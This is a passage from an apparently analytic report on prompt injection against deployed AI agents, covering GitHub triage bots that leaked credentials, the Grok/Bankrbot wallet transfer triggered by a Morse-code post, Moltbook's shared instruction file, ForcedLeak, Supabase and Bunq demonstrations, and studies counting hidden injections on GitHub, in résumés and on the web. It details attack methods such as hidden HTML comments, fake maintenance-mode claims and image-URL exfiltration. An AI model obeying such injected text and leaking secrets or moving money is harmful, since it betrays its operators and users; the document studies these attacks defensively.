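Daelman also writes that the pattern affects at least five Fortune 500 companies, which he does not name. He adds that only some of the workflows have a confirmed attack route, and that some require an account the project already trusts. CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you* noted that Aikido was withholding part of its evidence while it worked with those companies, so outsiders could not check this part of the research.

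In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published "Comment and Control", work he did with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, they got secrets out of three companies' agents:

- Anthropic's security reviewer ran commands after reading the title of a pull request, and then published credentials as if they were one of its security findings.
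- Google's agent gave up a full access key after reading an issue and its comments.
- GitHub's Copilot agent followed instructions in a hidden HTML comment and got past filters that were supposed to hide secrets and block network traffic.

Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* points out that the attacker needs no server to receive the stolen data, because the agent posts it on GitHub. The attacks on Anthropic's and Google's agents start without any action by the victim. With Copilot, someone at the project has to assign the issue to the agent first, but that person would not see the hidden text.

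All three companies confirmed the findings and paid rewards of $100 (Anthropic), $1,337 (Google) and $500 (GitHub). Anthropic rated its problem "critical" and blocked one command that the attack had used. Google added warnings to its agent's instructions. GitHub called the behaviour a known architectural limitation. Guan was unimpressed by these changes because the agents kept nearly all their tools. He believes a reworded attack would still work against Anthropic's reviewer, but he did not attempt a full one after the fix.

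Microsoft's June 2026 finding was closer to an ordinary software bug. Its researchers Edry and Eliahu examined Claude Code Action, the Anthropic software that Cline had used. According to trackr.live, the software hid secrets from the agent's shell commands but not from its file-reading tool. On Linux, a running program's settings, including any secrets, also appear as a file, which an agent under a stranger's influence could open. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.128 of Claude Code.

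GMO Flatt Security found a separate problem in Claude Code Action. In one mode, the software did not check whether the account that started it belonged to a person, so an attacker could get around the limit on who may trigger the agent. The company used the triage workflow in Anthropic's own Claude Code project as its example. The update for Microsoft's finding did not fix this problem, so operators needed both fixes.

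GitLost, an attack that the security company Noma published in July 2026, shows how a private project can leak through a public one. The target was an agent that could also read a private project. It was built with GitHub Agentic Workflows, the system behind GitHub Next's triage bot. Noma's researchers hid instructions in a public issue, and the agent fetched private material and posted it in a public comment. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that the workflow started when someone assigned the issue. Outsiders can't normally assign issues on GitHub, so an attacker would usually have to wait for a maintainer to do it.

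SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* treats GitLost as a defect in GitHub's system, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes it to how the workflow was set up. The set-up mattered because someone had to give the agent access beyond its own project before a stranger could misuse it.

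Elad Meged, a researcher at Novee Security, came closest to attacking live systems. He presented his work on agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that he stole secrets from the three companies' own projects, where the agents were running with default settings. According to *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026), one issue from an untrusted account was enough. Witts traces the attacks to trust decisions that developers built into the agents' code. If so, a model better at ignoring injected instructions would not fix the problem by itself.

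### Flaw or misconfiguration?

Daelman's findings partly support blaming the operators for several of these cases. Claude Code Action and OpenAI's equivalent both ignore strangers unless an operator changes a setting, and in OpenAI's case the operator must also weaken a second protection. He calls the Claude setting "extremely dangerous" and says that in his tests it almost always let an attacker extract a privileged credential.

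But a public triage bot can't keep that default, so it protects only operators who don't want a public bot. The argument also looks weaker when the operator is the company that makes the agent. Google's triage workflow had the flaw that Daelman described, GMO Flatt Security used Anthropic's workflow as its example, and Meged's attacks worked on all three companies' projects with default settings. If the developers of these tools set them up unsafely, volunteers who maintain a small project are unlikely to do better.

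Calling a problem a "misconfiguration" is still useful when it helps people see what to change. Anthropic fixed the file-reading gap for everyone who installed its update. No update from Anthropic would have separated Cline's bot from its release credentials, because Cline's maintainers had chosen the bot's tools and let the release job use the cache. GitHub's reply to Guan was about the agent's need to read strangers' text to do its work, which no update or setting removes. Guan agrees on this point, and says the injected text is "not a bug" but part of what the agent is there to process. They disagree about whether an agent that reads such text should also hold secrets and powerful tools.

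### How much weight the case reports can bear

One success is enough to show that a chain of steps is possible. Before Khan's work, a maintainer could reasonably have doubted that an issue title could lead to a software release through a cache the bot was not supposed to use. Khan's tests showed that the first step worked on a copy of the project, and events at Cline make it likely that the rest worked too.

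The reports are much less informative about how often such attacks happen or succeed. Researchers publish the attacks that worked, not the ones that a triage bot ignored. Khan's perfect record comes from an unstated number of attempts with one model, and the other researchers could revise their text until it succeeded. These results therefore don't give a value for the success rate *p* in the earlier calculations. Estimating *p* requires fixing the attacks in advance and counting the failures too, as Isbarov and colleagues did in their experiments. One probable theft also doesn't show how many other projects attackers have tried, or how many thefts nobody has noticed. The attack on Cline's bot was discovered because Khan was already watching the project and because the intruder eventually published something conspicuous.

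Many of these accounts also come from people with products to sell. Aikido's report on PromptPwnd recommends Aikido's scanner, StepSecurity's account of the Cline release includes a long list of steps for paying customers, and Snyk sells security tools and has a partnership with Cline. Such companies gain when a problem sounds new and widespread. Daelman, for example, describes his work as the first confirmed "real-world" demonstration of its kind, although he carried it out on a private copy. The companies that make or run the agents have the opposite incentive. Six days before someone used its stolen credential, Cline told Khan that users did not need to do anything.

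The most reliable facts are those that a company admitted despite having a reason to deny them. Google accepted Daelman's report and changed its workflow, Anthropic rated Guan's finding critical, and Cline admitted that it had deleted the wrong credential. No company has made a similar admission about the five unnamed Fortune 500 firms.

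## Incidents on social media, web forms and support desks

Outside software projects, strangers can reach agents through social media posts, web forms and support tickets, and those agents may control money or customer records instead of code. In September 2022, Twitter users found that a bot run by remoteli.io, a site for remote jobs, would obey posts that told it to ignore its instructions. They got it to claim responsibility for the 1986 Challenger disaster, among other things. The bot could only post text, so the harm was mostly embarrassment. By 2025, a bot on X (formerly Twitter) could move cryptocurrency.

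### How a chatbot came to have a wallet

Bankr's bot, Bankrbot, carries out cryptocurrency orders that people post on X in ordinary English. When an X account first interacts with the bot, Bankr automatically creates a wallet for that account, and the bot then treats the account's posts as orders about the wallet. This is reasonable for a person's account, since strangers can't normally post from it. But xAI's AI model, Grok, also has an X account and replies to people who tag it, so strangers have a lot of influence over what it posts.

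On 7 March 2025, a user asked Grok to name a new cryptocurrency token. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and Bankrbot created it. The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025) reports that an account then needed five million of Bankr's own tokens to create a new token. Grok's wallet didn't have enough, so someone in the Bankrbot community sent them, which gave the wallet the ability to create tokens. Trading in DRB and 16 later tokens then earned the wallet more than half a million dollars in fees within a week.

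The first loss came on the day DRB launched. According to *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025), a user manipulated Grok into handing over about 4 ETH of those fees, then worth less than $10,000. The Block doesn't mention this loss, but Peaster links to the post in which Grok gave the order and quotes the response from Bankr's founder, known as Deployer. Deployer announced that Bankr would stop responding to Grok in order to protect its future fees. He told The Block that Grok "was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet".

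### The transfer of 4 May 2026

Fourteen months later, Bankrbot reported sending 3 billion DRB from Grok's wallet to an address that turned out to be an attacker's. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) values the tokens at roughly $155,000 to $200,000 and describes how the attack reportedly worked.

The attacker first sent Grok's wallet a Bankr Club Membership, a pass in the form of an NFT (a unique digital item recorded on a blockchain). According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the pass enabled the full range of transfers for that wallet. The attacker then posted a message to Grok containing Morse code. Grok publicly replied with a plain English translation, which was an instruction to Bankrbot to send the tokens. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent them. The attacker moved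 the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, and within minutes the attacker's X profile was gone.

The Morse code may have helped the order past filters, but the attack depended on getting Grok to post the order. If the attacker had posted it in plain English from their own account, Bankrbot would presumably have applied it to the attacker's own wallet.

The payment is the best-documented part of the story because it is recorded on a public blockchain. The evidence for the earlier steps is weaker. The attacker's post disappeared, and CryptoSlate could not examine it. According to John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok's Wallet*, nobody has recovered the exact text, so the Morse code is known only from other people's descriptions. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) qualifies nearly every step with "reportedly" or "allegedly", and gives a version in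 which the user asked Grok both to translate the message and to relay it to Bankrbot. Grok posted that it had suffered a prompt injection attack, but this is weak evidence because a chatbot may just repeat what users have told it.

It is also unclear how much the membership pass mattered. John cites a user on X for the claim that the pass unlocked transfers. Grok's wallet sent 4 ETH in March 2025, before Bankr launched the membership, so transfers did not require a pass then. Bankr may have tightened its rules afterwards.

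The only explanation for why Bankr's bot was responding to Grok again comes from Bankr itself. Deployer said that an earlier version had a fixed rule to ignore Grok's replies, to stop one language model from passing injected orders to another, and that the rule was missing after Bankr rewrote the agent. This is credible because the March 2025 announcement shows that Bankr had once blocked Grok. The missing rule was probably that block, although Deployer's reported statement doesn't say so. Bankr could have caught the omission with a simple automated test that sent the new version a payment order from Grok's account.

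### Two bots doing their ordinary jobs

The fault was in how Bankr connected the two bots, neither of which had to malfunction for the attack to succeed. Grok was asked to decode a puzzle, an ordinary request for a public chatbot, and did so. Bankrbot then received a clear payment order from Grok's account, which owned the wallet, and paid. After the attack, Bankr's team explained, "Whoever controls that account controls the wallet." Strangers partly controlled what Grok's account posted, so they also partly controlled the wallet.

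This is Hardy's confused deputy spread over two systems. Grok's account had authority over the wallet, and a stranger without that authority used it by asking Grok for a translation. The case also shows how two agents can each appear to comply with Meta's Rule of Two but together have all three of the rule's properties. Grok read untrusted text and posted replies, but had no payment tool. Bankrbot had access to money and could send it, but its developers could have argued that it accepted commands only from each wallet's owner and so did not process untrusted input.

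Bankr seems to bear most of the responsibility, although in its statement it emphasized Grok's role, saying that an exploit "got grok to issue a transfer instruction". A more cautious Grok might have refused to write a payment order on a stranger's behalf. But xAI would have to anticipate every outside service that might act on Grok's posts, while Bankr only had to decide whose posts its own bot would obey. Bankr had also created the wallet automatically, and its founder had said publicly a year earlier that Grok could not look after one.

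Bankr has since added a stricter block on Grok's account and pointed wallet owners to optional controls, including a setting that stops the bot from acting on replies posted on X. But according to Deployer, nobody at xAI administers Grok's wallet, so there may be no one to turn these controls on. The block covers only Grok's account, so any other account that automatically answers strangers could create the same problem. Limits in the payment software, such as a spending cap or a list of approved recipients, could have stopped or reduced the transfer no matter which account gave the order.

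### Moltbook's shared instructions

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and comment, and people can only read. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026. Its design lets one publisher direct thousands of agents, whereas the attack on Grok's wallet used one post to reach one victim.

The owner of an OpenClaw agent agrees only once, by installing an add-on that tells the agent, through its checklist, to download Moltbook's instruction file regularly. The agent then follows whatever the file contains at each visit. Zerhoudi and colleagues say agents visit every 30 minutes. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gives an interval of about four hours, but also cites an analysis that found no reliable four-hour rhythm in the posts.

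This is more like an automatic software update written in English than prompt injection in the usual sense, because the owner has told the agent to obey the file. Anyone who controls the server, including an intruder, could give new orders to every agent that checks in, and those agents run on their owners' machines. The feed is a second route for attacks, open to anyone who registers an agent, and researchers have found injection attempts in its posts.

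There is some evidence that the agents do what the file tells them. Zerhoudi and colleagues used 41 archived snapshots to identify six changes to Moltbook's instructions between late January and early March 2026, and compared them with activity on the site. General advice, such as to upvote good posts, had little effect until Moltbook made it an explicit step in the checklist. Posts per day fell by half after Moltbook redesigned the checklist at the start of March. Before-and-after comparisons can't rule out other causes, and a rate limit may work simply because the server enforces it. But it is hard to explain why general advice had little effect until it was in the checklist unless many agents were working through the checklist step by step.

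The number of agents is less clear. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours of its launch, but Weidener and colleagues cite research by the security company Wiz that found only about 17,000 people owned them. The site did not limit the rate of registrations, and one researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. The number of owners is a better measure of the possible damage, because many accounts may run on the same machine with the same credentials. Even so, a single altered file could reach thousands of people's machines within hours, before most owners had any reason to check them.

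### Forms, tickets and bank transfers

Agents that read companies' contact forms and support tickets often have access to internal records, and researchers have demonstrated several attacks that exploit this access.

ForcedLeak, an attack by Noma Security, the company behind GitLost, targeted Salesforce's Agentforce. Businesses use Agentforce to build agents that work with their customer records. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature saves submissions from a form on a company's public website as records of potential customers, or "leads". Noma's researchers put instructions into such a form, and Salesforce stored them as part of a lead.

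Willison explains in *ForcedLeak* that the instructions had no effect until an employee asked the agent an ordinary question about that sales lead. The agent then read them along with the customer's details, looked up the email addresses of other leads, and put those in the web address of an image. When the image loaded on the employee's screen, the request sent the email addresses to an outside server.

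Salesforce limited which sites the page could load content from, but the trusted sites included a domain whose registration had expired. Anyone who registered it could have received the data. Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025), and it received a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce secured the domain again and began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses.

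Paganini (2025), in *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, attributes the attack to three weaknesses: poor checks on what entered the agent's context, a model that followed instructions too readily, and the gap in the rule about trusted sites. The fixes that Infosecurity Magazine describes address the third weakness. They make it harder to send data out, but they don't stop the model from following instructions in a form.

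In mid-2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated an attack against the database service Supabase that needed no outside server. It set up a test database for a support desk, with rules that limited which records each customer could see. Its researchers wrote instructions into a support ticket. When a developer used an AI coding assistant to read the tickets, the assistant followed the instructions and copied private data from elsewhere in the database into the ticket, where the customer who had opened it could read it.

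The rules on customers' access did not help, because the assistant used the developer's wider access. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) confirms that someone could build such a set-up with a default version of its connector, the software that links an AI model to the database. The researchers devised the scenario themselves, so it shows that the combination is dangerous but not that any real support desk lost data through it.

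*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test by the security company Blue41 on the assistant of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent a customer €0.02 with instructions in the payment description. When the customer asked the assistant for an overview of recent transactions, it read the description and presented a personalised phishing message. Blue41 sells this kind of testing and published the account as a case study, but it names Bunq as its client, so Bunq could easily contradict it.

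The risk was that a customer would trust a message inside the bank's own app, so the assistant did not have to move any money or reveal any data to the attacker. The narrow triage bot's comments carry the same risk, but a bank's customer has more to lose. A fraudster would be easier to trace at Bunq than on GitHub, because a payment normally comes from an account whose holder a bank has identified.

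### Shared features, and why payments are hard to undo

The table compares the four cases in which a stranger's text reached an agent with something valuable to misuse.

| Case | Where the stranger wrote | Who started the run | Result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok and Bankrbot | A public post on X | The stranger | A payment to the attacker | Real loss |
| ForcedLeak | A sales enquiry form | An employee | Customer data in an image request | Demonstration |
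| Supabase | A support ticket | A developer | Private data in the ticket | Demonstration on a test database |
| Bunq | The description of a payment | The customer | A phishing message in the bank's app | Demonstration during a security test |

In the three demonstrations, the stranger had to wait for someone to ask the agent a question. This gives only a little protection, because employees are supposed to look at sales enquiries and customers regularly check their transactions. A company that set its agent to process every new lead automatically would remove the delay. The person who asks the question has little chance of preventing the attack, since the hostile text arrives in a record they have good reason to open.

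All four attacks also sent their output through an ordinary feature of the product: a public reply, an image, a ticket or a chat message. Guan's attacks on GitHub agents did the same by posting stolen keys as comments. An operator who looks only for unusual network connections could miss most of these routes.

The cases differ more in what the victim can do afterwards. Once the network confirms a cryptocurrency payment, no bank or card company can cancel it. When intruders got into 14 Bankr wallets in a separate breach that May, Bankr's agent told a user that confirmed transactions can't be reversed, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached*. Bankr promised to reimburse the victims, but that doesn't recover the stolen money. CryptoSlate notes that recovery depends on the other party, public pressure or the police.

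Grok's wallet recovered most of its money. Deployer said 80% had come back and that he would discuss the rest with the DRB community. A Cryptopolitan article reposted by the exchange MEXC says all the money came back, converted into other cryptocurrencies. The 80% figure is more likely to be right, because BeInCrypto also reports a continuing dispute over the missing 20%. CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker kept some tokens as an informal reward for finding the flaw. A group called the DRB Task Force disputes this, calling the case theft, and says the attacker offered to return the 80% only after community members had obtained his personal details. If that is true, an attacker who stayed anonymous could have kept everything.

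Stolen data is in one way even harder to recover, because once an outsider has read a customer list, nobody can undo that. But stolen credentials often leave the victim some time to react. Cline's maintainers, for example, had eight days after removing the triage bot to delete the right npm credential. The payment from Grok's wallet left no time to react, because the harm was complete as soon as it went through.

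## How often public text is aimed at AI agents

Case reports show that a stranger's text can make an agent leak credentials or send money, but not how many strangers try. In 2026, several research groups searched large collections of public text for such attempts. The rates they found range from less than one in a million to nearly one in five, mainly because the groups counted very different things.

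### Searching GitHub for hidden text

The most careful count, by Nakibly and Babo, covers GitHub. It combines their complete set of 95 million new issues and pull requests with about 47.6 million issues, pull requests and comments from GH Archive, a partial public record of GitHub activity. The 142.7 million items date from August 2025 to September 2026.

Nakibly and Babo first tried searching for typical attack phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. A trial on one month of GitHub text left 123 candidates, of which 116 were false alarms. Many came from people discussing prompt injection or testing their defences against it, and others were ordinary English that happened to match. They therefore ignored the wording and searched for text hidden in HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display but agents can read.

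About 4.9 million items (3.4%) contained hidden text. A fast language model screened them and flagged 34,448, and a stronger model kept 13,141 of those. Nakibly and Babo then compared the hidden text with the templates that projects supply for new issues and pull requests. GitHub copies a project's template, including any hidden notes, into each new item, so a contributor can seem to have hidden text that the maintainers wrote. In 7,890 of the remaining items (60%), the hidden text came from a template. Reviewers examined the other 5,251 one at a time and confirmed that 2,281 contained text meant for AI agents, or about 16 per million items.

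The manual review made the biggest difference for attacks. The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of those 5,251 items as attacks, but the reviewers agreed with only 32. They also found 11 attacks that the model had put in another category, for a total of 43. The model's count was about 24 times the reviewers' count, which is a reason to be wary of other counts that rely on automatic labels.

The reviewers counted hidden text as an attack if it tried to make someone else's agent act against that person's or project's interests. They excluded owners' tests of their own agents and openly labelled tests that could do no harm. But they included six attempts to send data to services that researchers often use to prove an attack works, because such a service can also receive real secrets.

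### The 43 attacks

The 43 attacks are about one in every 3.3 million items. Nineteen of them (44%) tried to steal secrets. In July 2026, for example, someone sent Google's Gemini CLI project a bug report about access keys that contain special characters. In a hidden passage addressed to the project's agent for finding duplicate issues, the sender claimed that the agent was in a special maintenance mode and told it to copy the workflow's credential, in disguised form, to a place where a later step might publish it.

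Another 16 (37%) tried to get the agent to do an extra task. One account filed the same issue in 11 of its own projects on a single day. The issue contained instructions for any agent fixing the bug to first follow the account and "star" all its projects, which makes them look popular. Another attack used a game bot on the chat service Discord. The bot files its users' feature requests as GitHub issues, and its owner has a coding agent implement them. One user requested a new command that would also secretly award that user a million points.

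The other eight (19%) tried to forge an agent's verdict. An issue in a Microsoft project contained a fake note to the triage agent, claiming that someone had already reviewed the issue and telling the agent to give the answers that would let it through. This is judgement manipulation with a further consequence, because the project's software used the agent's verdict to decide what to admit.

The account with 11 identical issues distorts these percentages. Excluding it leaves 32 attacks, 59% of which tried to steal secrets, and lowers the overall rate to about one in 4.5 million. That account's issues were bait for visitors' agents, whereas 24 of the 43 attacks (56%) addressed a specific agent that the project itself ran: 17 triage agents, five agents in automated build and test workflows, and two code reviewers.

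Attackers mostly chose these targets deliberately. Nineteen attacks (44%) were on projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the search software company Elastic. Nine attacks (21%) included the names of the agent's own tools or output fields. Those names appear only in the project's workflow definitions, so the attackers must have read the definitions first, as the threat analysis predicted they could.

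Most attackers used established accounts. For the 35 attacks whose author still had an account, the median account was 2.8 years old at the time of posting. Only two were less than a month old, so blocking very new accounts would have stopped few of these attacks. These figures exclude throwaway accounts that have since disappeared, but at most eight attacks could have come from such accounts.

Some of these people were probably security researchers or bounty hunters, since several of the targeted projects offer rewards for reporting flaws, but Nakibly and Babo could not establish anyone's motive. The motive may make little difference to the target. The attack on Cline's triage bot probably led to an unauthorised release, and Bargury suspects that the attacker was also a bounty hunter.

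The hostile text usually stays online. When Nakibly and Babo checked on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact. Only one of the attacked projects had removed an attack, while the owner of the 11 bait issues had deleted seven of them. Maintainers had closed some of the other issues, but closing an issue leaves its text in place. An agent that searches old issues for duplicates could therefore read an attack months after a maintainer closed the issue.

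Nakibly and Babo also checked the introductory pages that maintainers had written for the two million most popular projects. They found attacks in only four: two original projects and a renamed copy of each, with the same text in the copy as in the original. One of the two texts was an encoded instruction for language models to buy a cryptocurrency. They found no attacks in a further sample of 250,000 newly created projects. Maintainers apparently have little interest in attacking their own users, so on GitHub the danger comes mostly from issues.

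### Projects that signal to their own agents

Most of the hidden text that Nakibly and Babo found is not hostile. In 374 cases (16%), the author was telling an AI tool how or what to write, including 43 requests for code reviews in Japanese. Another 345 (15%) were defensive, such as notes telling contributors' agents not to fill in a section meant for a person.

The largest group, with 1,519 findings (67%), consists of signals from projects to their own agents. In a project called aidevops, several agents share the work on open issues. An agent that wants an issue posts a hidden comment with its name and the time, waits eight seconds and rereads the discussion, and the agent with the earliest claim gets the issue. Other projects use hidden markers to record a task's progress or to give instructions to an AI reviewer. Nakibly and Babo included a marker only if they could trace it to an agent's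 instructions or a script in the project's agent software, or if it plainly addressed an AI. They dropped 502 others because they could not identify what was meant to read them.

These markers are ordinary text in a public discussion, so outsiders can imitate them. If the agents don't check who wrote a marker, a stranger could claim every open issue and leave the agents with nothing to do, and a forged approval would be worse. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that recorded an approval, a change ready to merge, or a skipped check.

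This is still a predicted weakness. Nakibly and Babo did not test whether the programs that read these markers check the author, and they found no attack that copied a marker a project actually uses. Five projects account for 56% of these findings. The median project has a single star, so few people would notice if a typical project went wrong.

Between June and September 2026, the rate at which projects used hidden text to signal to agents rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million new issues and pull requests, and the number of projects doing so rose from 11 to 69. This caused most of the rise in all hidden text aimed at agents, from 7.0 to 15.4 per million. Attacks showed no clear trend over the same months. A filter that removed all hidden text would also remove the projects' own signals.

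### Hidden text in résumés

Hidden text is far more common in résumés. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruiting software company hireEZ. Their software first searched for text that a person would be unlikely to see, such as tiny letters or white words on a white page. They then used a language model to classify whether each hidden passage was a deliberate attempt to influence screening. It flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%.

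In over 90% of these résumés, the hidden text was material that would look normal on a résumé, such as lists of skills, invented experience, or requirements copied from the job advertisement, and included no instructions to an AI system. Only about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained an explicit instruction, such as an order to recommend the applicant.

Hidden keywords don't fit the usual meaning of prompt injection well, because they don't steer a model away from its task. A screener that credits an applicant with a hidden skill is still doing what its operator asked, but it is relying on false or concealed evidence. The trick also works on older software that matches keywords. In the larger of the two collections, which goes back to 2019, the rate was already between 0.6% and 0.8% before language models became common in hiring. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell back to 0.67% by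 the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of detection caused the fall, but they have no direct evidence for either.

The researchers call their 1% figure a conservative lower bound because the software must have missed some cases. But it also produced false alarms, and manual checks suggest that about 86% of the flagged résumés were real cases, which would reduce the rate to about 0.9%. On a subset of about 62,000 résumés, a second detector and a manual check found 41 cases that the main software had missed, compared with roughly 110 estimated false alarms. The known errors therefore make the published figure slightly too high.

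The number of cases that both detectors missed is much less certain. Reviewers found no hidden text in 100 résumés that both had passed, but with a sample that small, the true share of passed résumés with hidden text could be as high as 3%, three times the published rate. The résumés came without hiring decisions, so there is no way to tell whether the hidden text helped anyone.

### Web pages

Website owners wrote most of the open-web text that tries to influence AI systems. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases associated with prompt injection. They checked the matches partly by hand and partly in groups of similar cases, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about ten per million addresses.

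Discussions of this work also cite figures of 15,387 injections and 13 per million. Both figures include 3,312 cases that Khodayari and colleagues found by searching two other search services directly for suspicious phrases. These cases are useful as examples, but they inflate the rate because nobody knows how many pages they came from.

Site operators placed 80.6% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites, often in technical headers that browsers never display. Another 17.6% were in material that others had supplied to a site, such as job advertisements. Only 220 injections, or 1.8%, were in users' comments and posts, which are the closest match on the web to a stranger's comment on GitHub. That is about one for every 5.5 million addresses searched, although many of the pages searched would have had no space for comments.

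The motives also differ from those on GitHub. More than half of the full set of 15,387 were meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by asking for random or meaningless output. Several thousand told AI companies not to reuse personal information or copyrighted work, or were meant to expose automated visitors by asking them to include a particular word in their reply. Only 13 were meant to obtain secrets. More were meant to manipulate judgements, with 502 demanding a positive review and 48 promoting a job candidate. Agents with valuable credentials don't read most web pages, so there is little to steal through them.

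A search for known phrases can miss prompt injections in other languages or unfamiliar wording. It also produces many false alarms. In Google's own scan, most matches were educational material about prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the scan drew on two to three billion crawled pages a month but left out social media, which Google planned to study separately.

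### Moltbook

Published rates are much higher on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, but much less reliable. In *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), Riegler and Gautam identified prompt injections in 506 of 19,802 posts (2.6%) from the site's first three days. One account wrote 60 of the 506, nearly all of them identical, asking agents to vote for the post and follow another account. The report describes its analysis of the posts' emotional tone in detail but doesn't explain how Riegler and Gautam identified the injections.

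Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, classed 7,173 of 39,026 posts (18.4%) as "action-inducing". They counted any post that contained at least one word or phrase from a list of terms that suggest an instruction, including "do", "use", "should" and "how to". A friendly recommendation of a cooking method would count. They did not try to judge intent, so the 18.4% measures how often agents give one another advice, not how common attacks are.

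In a third analysis, the rate of prompt injection depends heavily on how it is defined. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, used text patterns to find 15,915 "attack instances" in nine days of posts and comments, and classed only 3.7% of these as prompt injection. That is about 590 cases among 483,065 items, or 0.12%. But they put commands for Moltbook's own software in a separate category, which made up 61.5% of the attacks. Riegler and Gautam's main example of a prompt injection contains such commands. Combining the two categories raises the rate to about 2%.

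Individual labels are also questionable. One example of prompt injection in *Agents in the Wild* is a post that described a flaw in Moltbook's voting system and included code to exploit it. The post could cause harm, but it is closer to a published software exploit than to text that steers an agent away from its task. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) gives a later total of 9,247 posts with prompt injection. All these researchers drew on the same monitoring project at different times, so the differences between their rates reflect their methods more than Moltbook itself.

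### Comparing the rates

The table puts the counts on a common scale and states what each one includes.

| Where | Searched | What the researchers counted | Number found | Per million searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments | Hidden text meant for AI agents, for any purpose | 2,281 | 16 |
| GitHub | The same | Hidden attacks on someone else's agent | 43 | 0.3 |
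| Résumés | 196,682 résumés | Hidden text that seems intended to influence screening | 2,030 | 10,300 |
| Résumés | The same | Hidden instructions only | About 140 | 700 |
| Open web | 1.2 billion web addresses | Known injection phrases used as instructions | 12,075 | 10 |
| Open web | The same | Such phrases in users' comments and posts | 220 | 0.2 |
| Moltbook | 19,802 posts | Prompt injection, by an unexplained method | 506 | 26,000 |
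| Moltbook | 39,026 posts | Any word or phrase from a list that suggests an instruction | 7,173 | 184,000 |
| Moltbook | 483,065 posts and comments | Text patterns for prompt injection, without software commands | About 590 | 1,200 |

The two GitHub rows and the two résumé rows are the most useful to compare, because in both studies the researchers searched for hidden text and manually checked at least a sample. Explicit instructions alone are over 2,000 times as common in résumés as attacks are on GitHub. This is plausible because every applicant gains from a better score and can hide a sentence in a minute, while most people who file a bug report just want the bug fixed.

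This suggests that a typical résumé screener is likely to receive attempts to manipulate its judgement every week, while a typical GitHub triage bot may never receive an attack. A recruiter who screens a thousand résumés can expect about ten to contain hidden content and fewer than one to contain a hidden instruction.

### What the counts miss

Nakibly and Babo counted only hidden text, so their count excludes visible attacks like the one on Cline's triage bot, which used the issue's title. Their failed keyword trial offers rough evidence that visible attacks with familiar wording are also rare, since all but seven of its 123 candidates were false alarms. However, an attacker can easily avoid familiar wording.

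Coverage of comments is poor too. GH Archive was the only source of comments, and by August 2026 it held only about 2% as many new issues as Nakibly and Babo collected themselves. They found no attacks in comments, but the gap matters because many agents that respond to mentions read whole discussions. Manual review also could not recover anything that the language models had wrongly discarded.

Attackers can also remove the evidence. The attacker who targeted Cline replaced the hostile title within minutes. A crawler that arrives later misses the hostile text, even though the agent may have read it within seconds. When Khodayari and colleagues checked again in January 2026, about a third of the injections they had found in the body of web pages were gone.

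None of these counts measures how often an attack works. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the texts on 13 language models that were summarising web pages. Small models followed 8% of the injections when the page arrived as plain text, and larger models followed 2% to 3%. Summarising a page involves no tools, so this doesn't show what an agent with credentials would do. Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks against five models acting as the targeted agents. This is a closer test, but it doesn't show what happened to the real targets. On Moltbook, 4.9% of replies to attack posts appeared compliant, but an agent can agree with a post without acting on it.

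A low average is also a poor measure of the risk to any one project. Almost all of the 142.7 million GitHub items were probably in projects that had no agent to attack. An operator needs to know the rate among items that an agent with useful powers will read, and nobody has measured that.

The attacks on Gemini CLI suggest that the rate could be much higher for a single project. Nakibly and Babo found four attacks on the project between March and August 2026. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in a single sequence, and these four lie between numbers 21,573 and 28,901. That is four attacks in at most 7,329 items, or roughly one in 1,800. This estimate exaggerates the rate because the range begins and ends with an attack. But even counting every item the project had received by then, the rate is about one in 7,200, more than 400 times the average for GitHub as a whole.

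## Experiments on live repository workflows

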